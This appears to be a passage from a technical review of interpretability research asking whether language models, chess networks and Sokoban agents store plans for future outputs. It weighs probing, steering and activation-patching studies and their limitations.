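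No one appears to have published the colon-only test on these tasks, but three studies from 2026 ran similar tests. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* patched a single activation into the last position of the prompt. The model then answered without reasoning, so the patch did not have to influence a later answer.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered models only at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often had much of the same effect as steering throughout the output. It also changed the format of answers that came after a stretch of reasoning. An edit at one position can therefore have an effect long afterwards. But Zhu and Zhu inserted general behaviours, such as a format, and did not test whether a model uses an answer it has stored itself.

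*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the direction for the answer's token at the final token position and had the model write a new response. This switched 55% of answers between correct and incorrect in the most responsive case, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. That case had only 20 questions, and the researchers reported the result for whichever of four intervention strengths changed the answer's probability most. The strengths went up to ten times what is needed to remove the direction, so the intervention may have pushed the model away from the answer instead of just deleting information about it.

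### Directions that predict correctness

A probe can also predict whether a model's answer will be right. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering a model along a direction that predicts correctness makes its answers right more often. They trained a 3-million-parameter model on puzzles in which it combines some of six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out each calculation, marks where it abandons an attempt, and finishes with a formula, which is correct about 71% of the time.

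From early in the solution, probes predicted better than chance whether the final formula would be correct. By the end, their AUROC was about 0.94. Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model with three kinds of direction: probe weights, differences of means, and vectors trained to make a correct formula more likely.

None of the steering methods gave a consistent improvement. In the main comparison of attention heads, on 256 puzzles, the best two were a difference of means, which corrected five wrong answers and spoiled four correct ones, and a trained vector, which corrected five and spoiled three. Steering all 22 available heads with probe weights corrected three and spoiled seven. Steering at more positions changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

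Sadeghi and Becker found that an accurate probe can give a poor direction for steering. That probably doesn't fully explain the failure of steering here, because vectors built for steering also failed. But steering towards "correct" differs from steering towards "yes" because it doesn't specify what to write. The right formula is different for each puzzle, and six numbers can be arranged into about 31 million expressions. The model could therefore use an estimate of its own success, for example to decide when to abandon an attempt, even if raising that estimate doesn't help it find the right formula. Steering did change how often the model abandoned attempts, but not in a consistent direction.

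### Early answers in reasoning models

Steering has worked better in some reasoning models than it did in GPT-OSS 20B. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B decide whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service. Probes predicted this decision before the reasoning began, with an AUROC above 0.9. The strongest steering they tried flipped 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether it pushed toward or away from a tool call. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions.

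Esakkiraja and colleagues computed their vector from activations just before the reasoning but added it during the whole run, so their result has the same limitation as Cox and colleagues' result. Their data suggest that much of the effect arises during the reasoning. On one benchmark, the strongest steering towards a tool call flipped 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned first, but only 29% when it did not. If steering worked mainly by changing a decision stored before the reasoning, it should work at least as well when the model acts on that decision immediately.

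Other researchers have interrupted models partway through their reasoning to see what they would answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models often switch from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had GPT-OSS 20B choose moves in a simple maze. Its preferred move typically stabilized about halfway through the reasoning. In the first tenth, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 for guessing among four moves.

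How early an answer is available depends strongly on the task. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports results on school mathematics problems for Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B, two sizes that Cox and colleagues also tested. After the first step of reasoning, the models could correctly answer fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually solved.

An answer that can be read early may also differ from the model's final answer. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model usually recommended walking, even though the car has to be there. Jo used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read Qwen's activations just before its recommendation. The second model read "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, including five of the six in which Qwen then recommended driving. The sample is small, but these five runs suggest that reasoning can overturn an early preference.

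A probe may also detect an answer that the model is about to mention but will not choose. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate in 96.6% of cases, but a probe for the final answer was right in 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

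They got the opposite result with Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions. The final answer was easier to decode than the next option the model would mention, and it was decodable even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. The probe was therefore not just detecting which answer was correct, a possibility that Cox and colleagues' results do not rule out.

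Han and colleagues also intervened at a single position in the puzzles, replacing the activation just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate with the activation from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any intervention. Since the final answer was barely decodable at these positions, the experiment doesn't show what a similar replacement would do where the answer can be decoded early.

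## Story content and other properties of a whole response

Probes can also predict properties that belong to a response as a whole, such as its length or the animal that will appear in a story. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on activations at the end of the prompt to predict six of them:

- the number of tokens in the response
- the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem
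- the animal that the model introduces into a story
- the option the model picks in a multiple-choice question after explaining its choice
- whether the model answers a difficult question correctly
- whether the model is right to agree or disagree with a factual statement

They define "response planning" as the ability of such a probe to make non-trivial predictions, and conclude that the models plan at least part of their responses in advance. They did not change any activations, and they leave open for future research whether the models use this information.

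### What the prompt gives away

Dong and colleagues tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base versions. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, predicted and actual response lengths had a Spearman correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the probe ranked every response correctly by length. For the number of reasoning steps, the correlation was 0.82. When the probes made predictions for a different dataset, the correlations fell to 0.64 and 0.66. For the other four properties, the probes did better than random guessing.

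To keep the probes from succeeding just by detecting the next token, the researchers told the models to explain before answering and left out stories in which the animal appeared in the first two words. But a property can be easy to predict from the prompt even if it can't be predicted from the next token. A question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem is likely to get a longer answer than a request for a date, and a complicated maths problem takes more steps than a simple one. Without a text-only baseline, it is unclear how much the activations improve the prediction.

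Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The base models' estimates barely correlated with the actual lengths, and the chat models did only slightly better. Dong and colleagues infer that models hold more information about their plans than they can report. However, each probe had learned from many examples how long a particular model's answers tend to be. The model had no such feedback, so the probe might estimate length better than the model even if the model had no plan to report.

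### Which animal enters the story

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added an intervention. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked it to continue with one sentence that introduces a new animal. From 1,000 stories, they kept those with the model's four most common animals, usually at least 600 per model. They trained a probe to predict the animal from the activation at the last token of the prompt.

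They scored the probe by its F1, which combines two measures. For foxes, *precision* is the share of the probe's "fox" predictions that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the fox stories that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the model writes 40 fox stories, and the probe predicts "fox" 50 times, 30 of them correctly. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. *Macro* F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four animals, so a probe cannot get a high score by always naming the most common one. Random guessing would give about 0.25.

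In Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also tested, macro F1 was between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer except the first. It was close to 0.6 in Qwen3 8B and 32B, and below 0.5 in the other Qwen3 models.

For the intervention, Hanna and Ameisen paired each prompt with a randomly chosen donor prompt that had led to a different animal. They replaced the activations at the last token of the original prompt, in all layers, with those from the donor. This forces the model to begin its sentence with the same token as in the donor run, but it can still use the original story for the rest. Every model they patched produced the donor's animal in fewer than 10% of cases and kept its original animal in more than 70%. They did not patch Qwen3 32B because their software did not support it.

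Some of the apparent successes may be accidental. If a disturbed model switched at random to one of the other three common animals, a third of the switches would match the donor. Starting the sentence with the donor's first token could also lead to a different animal. Patching from a prompt that had led to the *same* animal would show how often the procedure changes the animal for these reasons, but Hanna and Ameisen do not report this control.

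The failures have several possible explanations too. The story's first sentence is still in the prompt, so a model that chooses its animal only when it needs one will usually make the same choice again. A model that had chosen early might have stored its choice at several positions, and the patch changed only the last one. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that they would need to change all the relevant features to get a strong effect. Their result is evidence against a choice that depends only on the last token, where the probe reads it, but not against every kind of early choice.

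Because every prompt ends with the same instruction, an experimenter could patch all of the instruction's tokens and leave only the story sentence unchanged. If the original animal still appeared, the model would probably be getting it from the story sentence. Llama-3 8B would be a good model to start with, because the original patch affected it more than the Qwen3 models.

The continuations also show little sign of backward planning. In one of them, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". Many other animals could be small and curious, so the model could have produced the words before "fox" without already representing "fox".

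### Response length

The text of the prompt explains part of a probe's success at predicting length. In *How Much is Left?*, always guessing the median length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to school maths problems gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A predictor that used the words and length of the prompt reduced this to 50.5, and a linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt reduced it to 42.3. The text predictor achieved half of the probe's improvement. The model chose its tokens partly at random, so repeated answers to the same problem differed from their typical length by about 35 tokens. No predictor that sees only the prompt could have an average error much below that.

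The researchers then steered the model with a related probe, which they had trained to predict how many tokens remained. They added the probe's direction at layer 24 of 32, at every position as the model wrote. Answers averaged 227 tokens without steering, 155 with the strongest steering towards shorter answers and 283 with the strongest steering towards longer ones. The researchers chose the layer and the range of strengths after seeing the results. At layer 8, steering that should have lengthened the answers shortened them.

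A model writes until it selects a special token that ends the response. Steering at every position could make that token more or less likely, which would change the length even if the model never estimated it. The researchers say their experiment does not show whether the unaltered model uses the estimate. They also did not compare the probe's direction with random directions.

*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering changed how many tokens the models spent on reasoning but not how long their final answers were, so the vector did not just make the models stop sooner in general. But reasoning models usually end their reasoning with a special token, and steering might have affected only that token's score. Models that reasoned less also tended to solve fewer problems.

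### The next paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a whole paragraph from Llama 3.2 3B's activations at the break before it. One method uses a linear map to turn the activations into a vector that a separate network can convert into text. The other method copies the activations at the break into a run whose prompt is only a paragraph break, and lets Llama continue.

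A language model judged how well the decoded text matched the real paragraph. With the linear map, 76% of the decoded texts were at least on a related subject, compared with 4% of those that Llama wrote from the blank prompt. The 4% rose to 51% when Llama was given the paragraph's first ten tokens. But only 3% of the texts from the linear map shared more than basic details with the original, compared with 15% for the other method and 17% when Llama was given five tokens.

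The model wrote documents from prompts that gave a title and a list of topics, so the document's topic alone would often be enough to guess the subject of the next paragraph. When Llama could read all the earlier text, 99% of the paragraphs it wrote were at least on a related subject. Pochinkov and colleagues did not test a separate text-only predictor, which would help show how much of their decoders' success the topic explains. They tried to decode an outline of the whole document from the end of the prompt, but recovered little beyond the general subject. They decoded an outline about *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species about a metre tall, as "small-scale dinosaurs".

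A test with Gemma 2 9B gives better evidence that the paragraph break holds information about what comes next. The model wrote a paragraph on one topic, such as blockchain, followed by one on an unrelated topic, such as Mayan architecture. The researchers copied activations from different positions into the blank prompt and compared the resulting text with the second topic. The average similarity was 0.12 for positions before the break, 0.48 for the break and 0.65 for positions after it, an increase that the topic of the first paragraph cannot explain.

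Two further experiments altered the runs, but neither tested whether the model uses the information. In one, Pochinkov and colleagues combined activations from two runs at the paragraph break, taking some layers from each, to see which layers determined the topic. Layers about 60% to 80% of the way through the network had the strongest effect. In the other, they replaced a nearby token with a paragraph break. With the break five tokens early, the decoded text had a similarity of 0.45 to the second paragraph, which suggests that a break can cause the information to appear sooner. This worked in some cases but not in general.

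Both experiments measured the text that Llama or Gemma wrote from the blank prompt, not the original document's continuation, so they are a form of decoding, as in *Future Lens*. Pochinkov and colleagues say further research is needed to establish whether the information has a causal role.

### Kinds of event in a long story

Jung and colleagues measured how far ahead a probe can predict in events instead of tokens. They gave four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters the prompt "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. GPT-6 Sol then identified 23,355 main events, about 12 per story, and gave each one or more of three labels:

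- *internal*, for a change within a character, such as a decision
- *social*, for a change between characters, such as a new alliance
- *world-state*, for an external change, such as an object changing hands

Three people checked the events in 30 of OLMo's stories, and a majority of them accepted 92% as main events.

At the end of each event, Jung and colleagues used probes to predict the labels of later events. They measured average precision, which is high when events with a label get higher scores than events without it. The baseline is a predictor that gives every event the same score, and its average precision equals the label's frequency. The table shows average precision for the next event, averaged over the three labels. The last column gives the longest unbroken run of events, starting from the next one, for which the probe was significantly better than this baseline.

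| Model | Label frequency | Better text predictor | Probe | Events ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 4 |

The two text predictors used a separate model's embeddings of the story so far. The probes significantly outperformed both at predicting the next event, but not at predicting any later one. In Gemma, the better text predictor scored slightly higher than the probe from three to eleven events ahead.

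Much of the long-range success may therefore come from information evident in the story. An unresolved quarrel makes a later reconciliation more likely, whether or not the model has planned one. Position in the story also helps. A predictor given only the number of sentences and tokens the model had written scored 0.51 to 0.59 for the next event, also better than the label-frequency baseline.

The advantage for the next event is more interesting, but events are on average only 344 characters apart, or about 60 words. The probe may be reading information about the sentence the model is about to write. Jung and colleagues note that this information could be what Wu and colleagues call breadcrumbs.

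### Steering towards social events

Jung and colleagues steered OLMo with a probe that predicts whether the next event will be social, to test whether the probe's direction affects the story. They added this direction at layer 27 of 64, at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model wrote. They measured the strength of each push in standard deviations of the activations along that direction. For each strength, they generated 100 stories with a push towards social events, 100 with a push away from them, 100 with a random push of the same size and 100 without steering.

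In unsteered stories, about 40% of the events were social. The table shows how many percentage points each push added to or subtracted from that share:

| Strength | Towards social | Away from social | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +6 | −6 | −3 |
| 8 | +4 | −14 | −3 |
| 16 | +17 | −24 | −7 |
| 32 | +26 | −33 | −8 |

At strengths of 16 and 32, steering clearly worked in both directions. The random push also reduced the share of social events, so some of the 24-point drop at strength 16 may be due to general disturbance. Compared with the random push, steering at that strength raised the share by 24 points or lowered it by 18, depending on the direction. However, Jung and colleagues tried only one random direction, and others might have different effects.

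No push of up to four standard deviations had a statistically significant effect compared with no steering. Activations in ordinary stories are seldom more than two or three standard deviations from their average along this direction, so a push of 16 takes them far outside their usual range. The experiment shows that a strong push can control the mix of events, but it provides little evidence that the differences between ordinary stories along this direction do.

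Steering also affected the other kinds of event. At strength 16, steering towards social events reduced the share of internal events by 7 percentage points and the share of world-state events by 10. Steering the opposite way increased the share of internal events by 12 points. An event can have several labels, so a rise in social events doesn't have to reduce the others. The direction seems to change what kind of story OLMo writes, not just how often relationships change.

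Story quality suffered mainly at the highest strength. Of the 100 stories steered towards social events at strength 32, the annotating model flagged 8 as repetitive and 5 as incoherent, and found no events in 7. At strength 16, it flagged none of the stories steered towards social events. Among those steered away from social events, it flagged 3 as incoherent and found no events in 4. Jung and colleagues counted stories without events as having a social share of zero, which exaggerates the effect of steering away from social events. But the social share at strength 16 still dropped by about 23 points when they included only cases where all four versions of a story contained events.

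The main limitation is that the steering was applied at every token. If the direction makes a model more likely to write about relationships, adding it throughout will produce more social events even if the model stores nothing about the next one. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not show that an activation at the end of one event determines the next event, or that the direction has this role without steering.

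### The failure in Gemma

The probe predicted Gemma's next social event at least as well as OLMo's. Its average precision was 0.67 in Gemma and 0.68 in OLMo, even though social events were less common in Gemma's stories. But in a pilot experiment with 30 stories per condition, steering Gemma never had the intended effect in both directions. Pushes of up to four standard deviations had no significant effect. At eight, steering in either direction reduced the share of social events, and the annotating model flagged as incoherent 22 of the 30 stories steered towards social events and 29 of the 30 steered away from them. At 16 and 32, it flagged every story and found no events. In OLMo's pilot, it flagged at most 2 of the 30 stories in any condition.

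Gemma may not use the information that the probe reads, but the experiment cannot establish that. Jung and colleagues steered each model at a single layer, along a direction from logistic regression, and a direction from the difference of means might have worked better. The stronger pushes also could not have revealed a subtler effect, because so many of the stories were incoherent.

Jung and colleagues suggest patching a single position to test whether a model uses the information. For example, an experimenter could replace the activation at the end of one event with an activation from a story where a social event came next, then let the model continue without further changes. The next event is the best target for this test because it is the only event that the probes predicted better than the text did.

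## Planned moves in board-game and puzzle networks

Jung and colleagues had to rely on a second language model to judge whether steering had added social events to a story. In a game, experimenters can usually use the rules to check the effect of an intervention. If they change a planned route to pass to the left of a wall instead of the right, the network should go left and still reach its destination. A network that the intervention had only damaged would be unlikely to do both.

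When a puzzle has only one winning line, the experimenter also knows which later move to look for. Many game networks compute a separate activation for each board square, which suggests where information about a move might be stored.

### The third move in a chess puzzle

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence of this kind from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. They studied the network alone, which takes a board and gives a probability for every legal move. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats the 64 squares as tokens. Unlike in a language model, attention can carry information between any two squares.

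In one of the puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook delivers checkmate on h4. The question is whether Leela uses information about the rook move (the third move, counting Black's reply) when it chooses the knight move.

The experiments used about 22,500 puzzles, filtered from 900,000. A puzzle was kept only if Leela gave each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50% and a much smaller chess network gave each of them no more than 10%. This removes puzzles that simple rules of thumb can solve, but it also limits the evidence to the 2.5% of puzzles most likely to require look-ahead. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, often to capture a sacrificed piece.

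A probe given the first move's destination square predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe was not computing the third move by itself.

For the patching experiment, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each board, such as removing a pawn, so that the winning move was no longer good. They then copied activations from the altered board into the original run, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They compared this with the most influential of 61 other squares in each puzzle, which averaged 0.55. (They left out the altered square and the first move's landing square, which have large effects for obvious reasons.)

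One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the head's attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing its other 4,095 weights together. Other heads attend along the paths that one type of piece, such as a rook, can take. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from reading that move's landing square, which lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. Doing the same to heads for other types of piece had little effect.

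The effects were generally much weaker when the first two moves landed on different squares. In those puzzles, zeroing the single weight in layer 12 even had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095.

Leela starts its computation again from the new board after every move, so a stored third move can't cause Leela to play that move later. The experiments test whether information about a later move affects an earlier one, much as a planned noun can affect the choice between "a" and "an". Disturbing this information makes the correct first move less likely. Jenner and colleagues did not insert a different third move and check whether Leela's first move changed to suit it, so there is no target rate.

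### Longer lines and overridden solutions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the first move in most types of puzzle, but the size of the effect depended heavily on which moves shared a square. Probes could also decode the opponent's replies, but patching a reply's own landing square had no significant direct effect.

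Cruz also examined puzzles with two good lines of play, to which Leela gave roughly equal probability. Patching the activation at the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is closer to a test of redirection, because there is no reason general damage would favour the other line. Cruz still concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. For instance, the activation at h4 might record that a rook there would attack the king, which is a fact about the current board.

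A more serious challenge comes from 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer of Leela yielded the correct move but the final output did not. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found these puzzles in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by passing each layer's activations through Leela's output stage to see which move it would produce at that point. Jenner and colleagues had excluded such cases by keeping only puzzles that Leela solved.

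Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests on these puzzles and got similar results, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. Leela played a different move even though probes could decode the winning line and disturbing that line made the correct first move even less likely. A readout can therefore affect the output's probabilities and still predict the wrong output. An experimenter who measured only log odds would not notice that the prediction was wrong.

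Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to a preference for safe moves in the late layers. When they steered Leela against that preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This supports their explanation. However, more than three quarters of the correct moves were checks, and a similar share were captures, so a general push towards aggressive play might favour such moves even if Leela had not looked ahead.

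### Changing a route in Sokoban

Sokoban allows a more direct test because experimenters can write a different route into the activations. In this puzzle, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The networks in these studies are small and recurrent. They carry an internal state from each step of the game to the next and update it several times before every move. They learned to solve levels through reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game's rules.

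In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of probe on the activation at each square. One predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either probe can also predict that the event will never happen. Both did far better than probes trained on only the board.

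They then designed levels with a short route, which the unaltered agent takes, and a longer one. To redirect the agent, they added the probe's vector for "never" at squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added vectors of similar length from untrained probes at the same squares.

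| Layer altered | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors clearly did better, and damage alone can't explain their success because the agent still had to finish the level. It also had to work out most of the new route, since the intervention supplied only the first direction. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the probe could decode the rest of the long route after four steps.

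However, the random vectors' success rates for the agent's route varied so much that at least one of the five at each layer must have worked in more than half of the levels. Disturbing the squares on the short route may therefore sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because each set of 200 levels consists of 25 designs, each rotated and reflected to make eight versions.

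### Smaller effects on difficult levels

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on difficult levels from a standard collection. They made the smallest change that raised a probe's score to a chosen value *α*:

*h* ← *h* + max(0, *α* − *h*·*p*) *p*/‖*p*‖²

Here *p* is the probe's weight vector. If the score is already above *α*, the activation stays the same. For probes that predict a direction, the intervention also sets the scores for the other directions to zero.

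The table shows how well each of four probes predicted the future and how often altering the activation changed the agent's action as intended. In the best case, an alteration counts as a success if any of the possible alternatives worked without getting a box stuck.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average success | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
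| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Changes that would have pushed a box into a dead end seemed less likely to work, which explains some of the gap between the last two columns for boxes. But the best case also allows several attempts, so the average is the fairer measure of whether a particular change works.

Taufeeque and colleagues' probe for the next box predicted slightly better than their probe for the agent's direction, but altering the activations it read almost never had the intended effect. Altering those for the agent's direction also had little effect, although Bush and colleagues had redirected the agent's route in at least 90% of their levels. Bush and colleagues altered several squares, in levels that gave the agent a clear choice between two walking routes. Taufeeque and colleagues altered only the current square of the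 box, target or agent, so activations elsewhere could still contain the old plan.

When the intervention stopped, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. In a nearly empty level, for example, the intervention imposed a route for four steps, and the network switched to a shorter one on the fifth.

### Reading the route without a probe

The weak result for the agent's direction was partly due to the probe. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that 59 of the network's 96 channels represent routes. Each channel holds one number per square, and one of the 59, for instance, is strongly active at squares from which a box will be pushed right. The researchers could therefore change a route by editing these channels directly.

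| What they changed | Success with channels | Best case with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 53.2% | 20.7% |
| Next action, channels nearest the output | 99.7% | – |

For the agent's direction, the success rate more than doubled. An experimenter using only the probe would have greatly underestimated how much the network uses this information. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the route. This conclusion is too strong for the box probe, whose result was within the margin of error of the channels' result. The agent's channels should have little effect while it is pushing a box, and the experiment did not exclude those cases.

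The highest score is the weakest evidence of planning because it comes from changing the channels for the next action. Those channels feed almost directly into the output, so changing them is much like raising a word's score just before a language model writes it.

The researchers also tested whether the network depends on the stored routes. At each step, they erased what the 59 route channels had carried over from the previous step and recomputed the channels from the current board. This lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. The same procedure lowered it by 10.5% when applied to the other 37 channels and by 41.3% when applied to 37 randomly chosen route channels, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference. Because the network could still recompute each channel, this ablation should keep activations closer to their normal range than setting them to zero throughout.

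In a final example, they wrote two partial routes into the network's state before the first step and then let it run. One route was 13 squares long and the other 7, but each needed only two more squares to reach the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two, it chose the shorter. The stored route affected later behaviour without further intervention, which steering at every step can't show, but this was only one specially designed level.

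### Block-stacking in language models

In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained two language models, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, to rearrange piles of coloured blocks. The prompt gives the starting piles and the desired ones, and the model fills in which block to pick up or where to put it, in up to six steps. Both models produced fully correct plans for just over 60% of the hardest puzzles, and the researchers analysed 400 of these correct plans.

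At the first step, a probe predicted the colour needed at the sixth step with 51% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing among six colours. But the prompt contains the starting and desired piles, which largely determine the correct plan, and Men and colleagues do not compare the probe with a predictor that sees only the text.

Men and colleagues also intervened on the model, but not on the information that the probe decodes. They blocked attention to the colours in all the earlier steps of the written plan, then restored one step at a time. Restoring only the second step raised the probability of the correct answer at the sixth step by 0.24. They take this as causal proof that the model looks ahead, but a model that considers only its next action would also need to know which blocks it had already moved. The experiment shows that later choices depend on earlier text, and the only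 evidence that the model represents future steps in advance comes from decoding.

A direct test would use two puzzles with the same first step but different later ones. An experimenter could patch the activations at the first step from one puzzle into the other, leave the prompt unchanged, and check whether the later steps followed the plan for the puzzle the activations came from. The experimenter could use the rules to determine whether each new step was legal and which piles it was building.

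### What carries over to language models

The Sokoban results are good evidence that a neural network can store a route and use it, and that probes can underestimate this use. They are weaker evidence of how often language models do the same, because the training is different. Sokoban agents receive rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels, so taking later moves into account helps them earn more reward. Leela's network learned to match the choices of a search that looks ahead. Training on next-token prediction rewards such preparation only indirectly. The difference may be smaller for language models that also undergo reinforcement learning, such as DeepSeek-R1, which Bush and colleagues mention as a reason to study planning in agents.

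The Sokoban network and a language model also differ in what can happen to a plan after an experimenter alters it. The Sokoban network receives the whole board as input each time it updates its state, so it can replace a route that an experimenter has written into that state. A language model does not revise the activations at a line break once it has computed them, though later positions can bypass them by attending to the original rhyme word.

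Stored information is also harder to find in a language model. In a board game, researchers can start looking for a planned move at the square it involves, but a planned word has no obvious place in the text before it. Few of a language model's outputs are as easy to check as a route in Sokoban.
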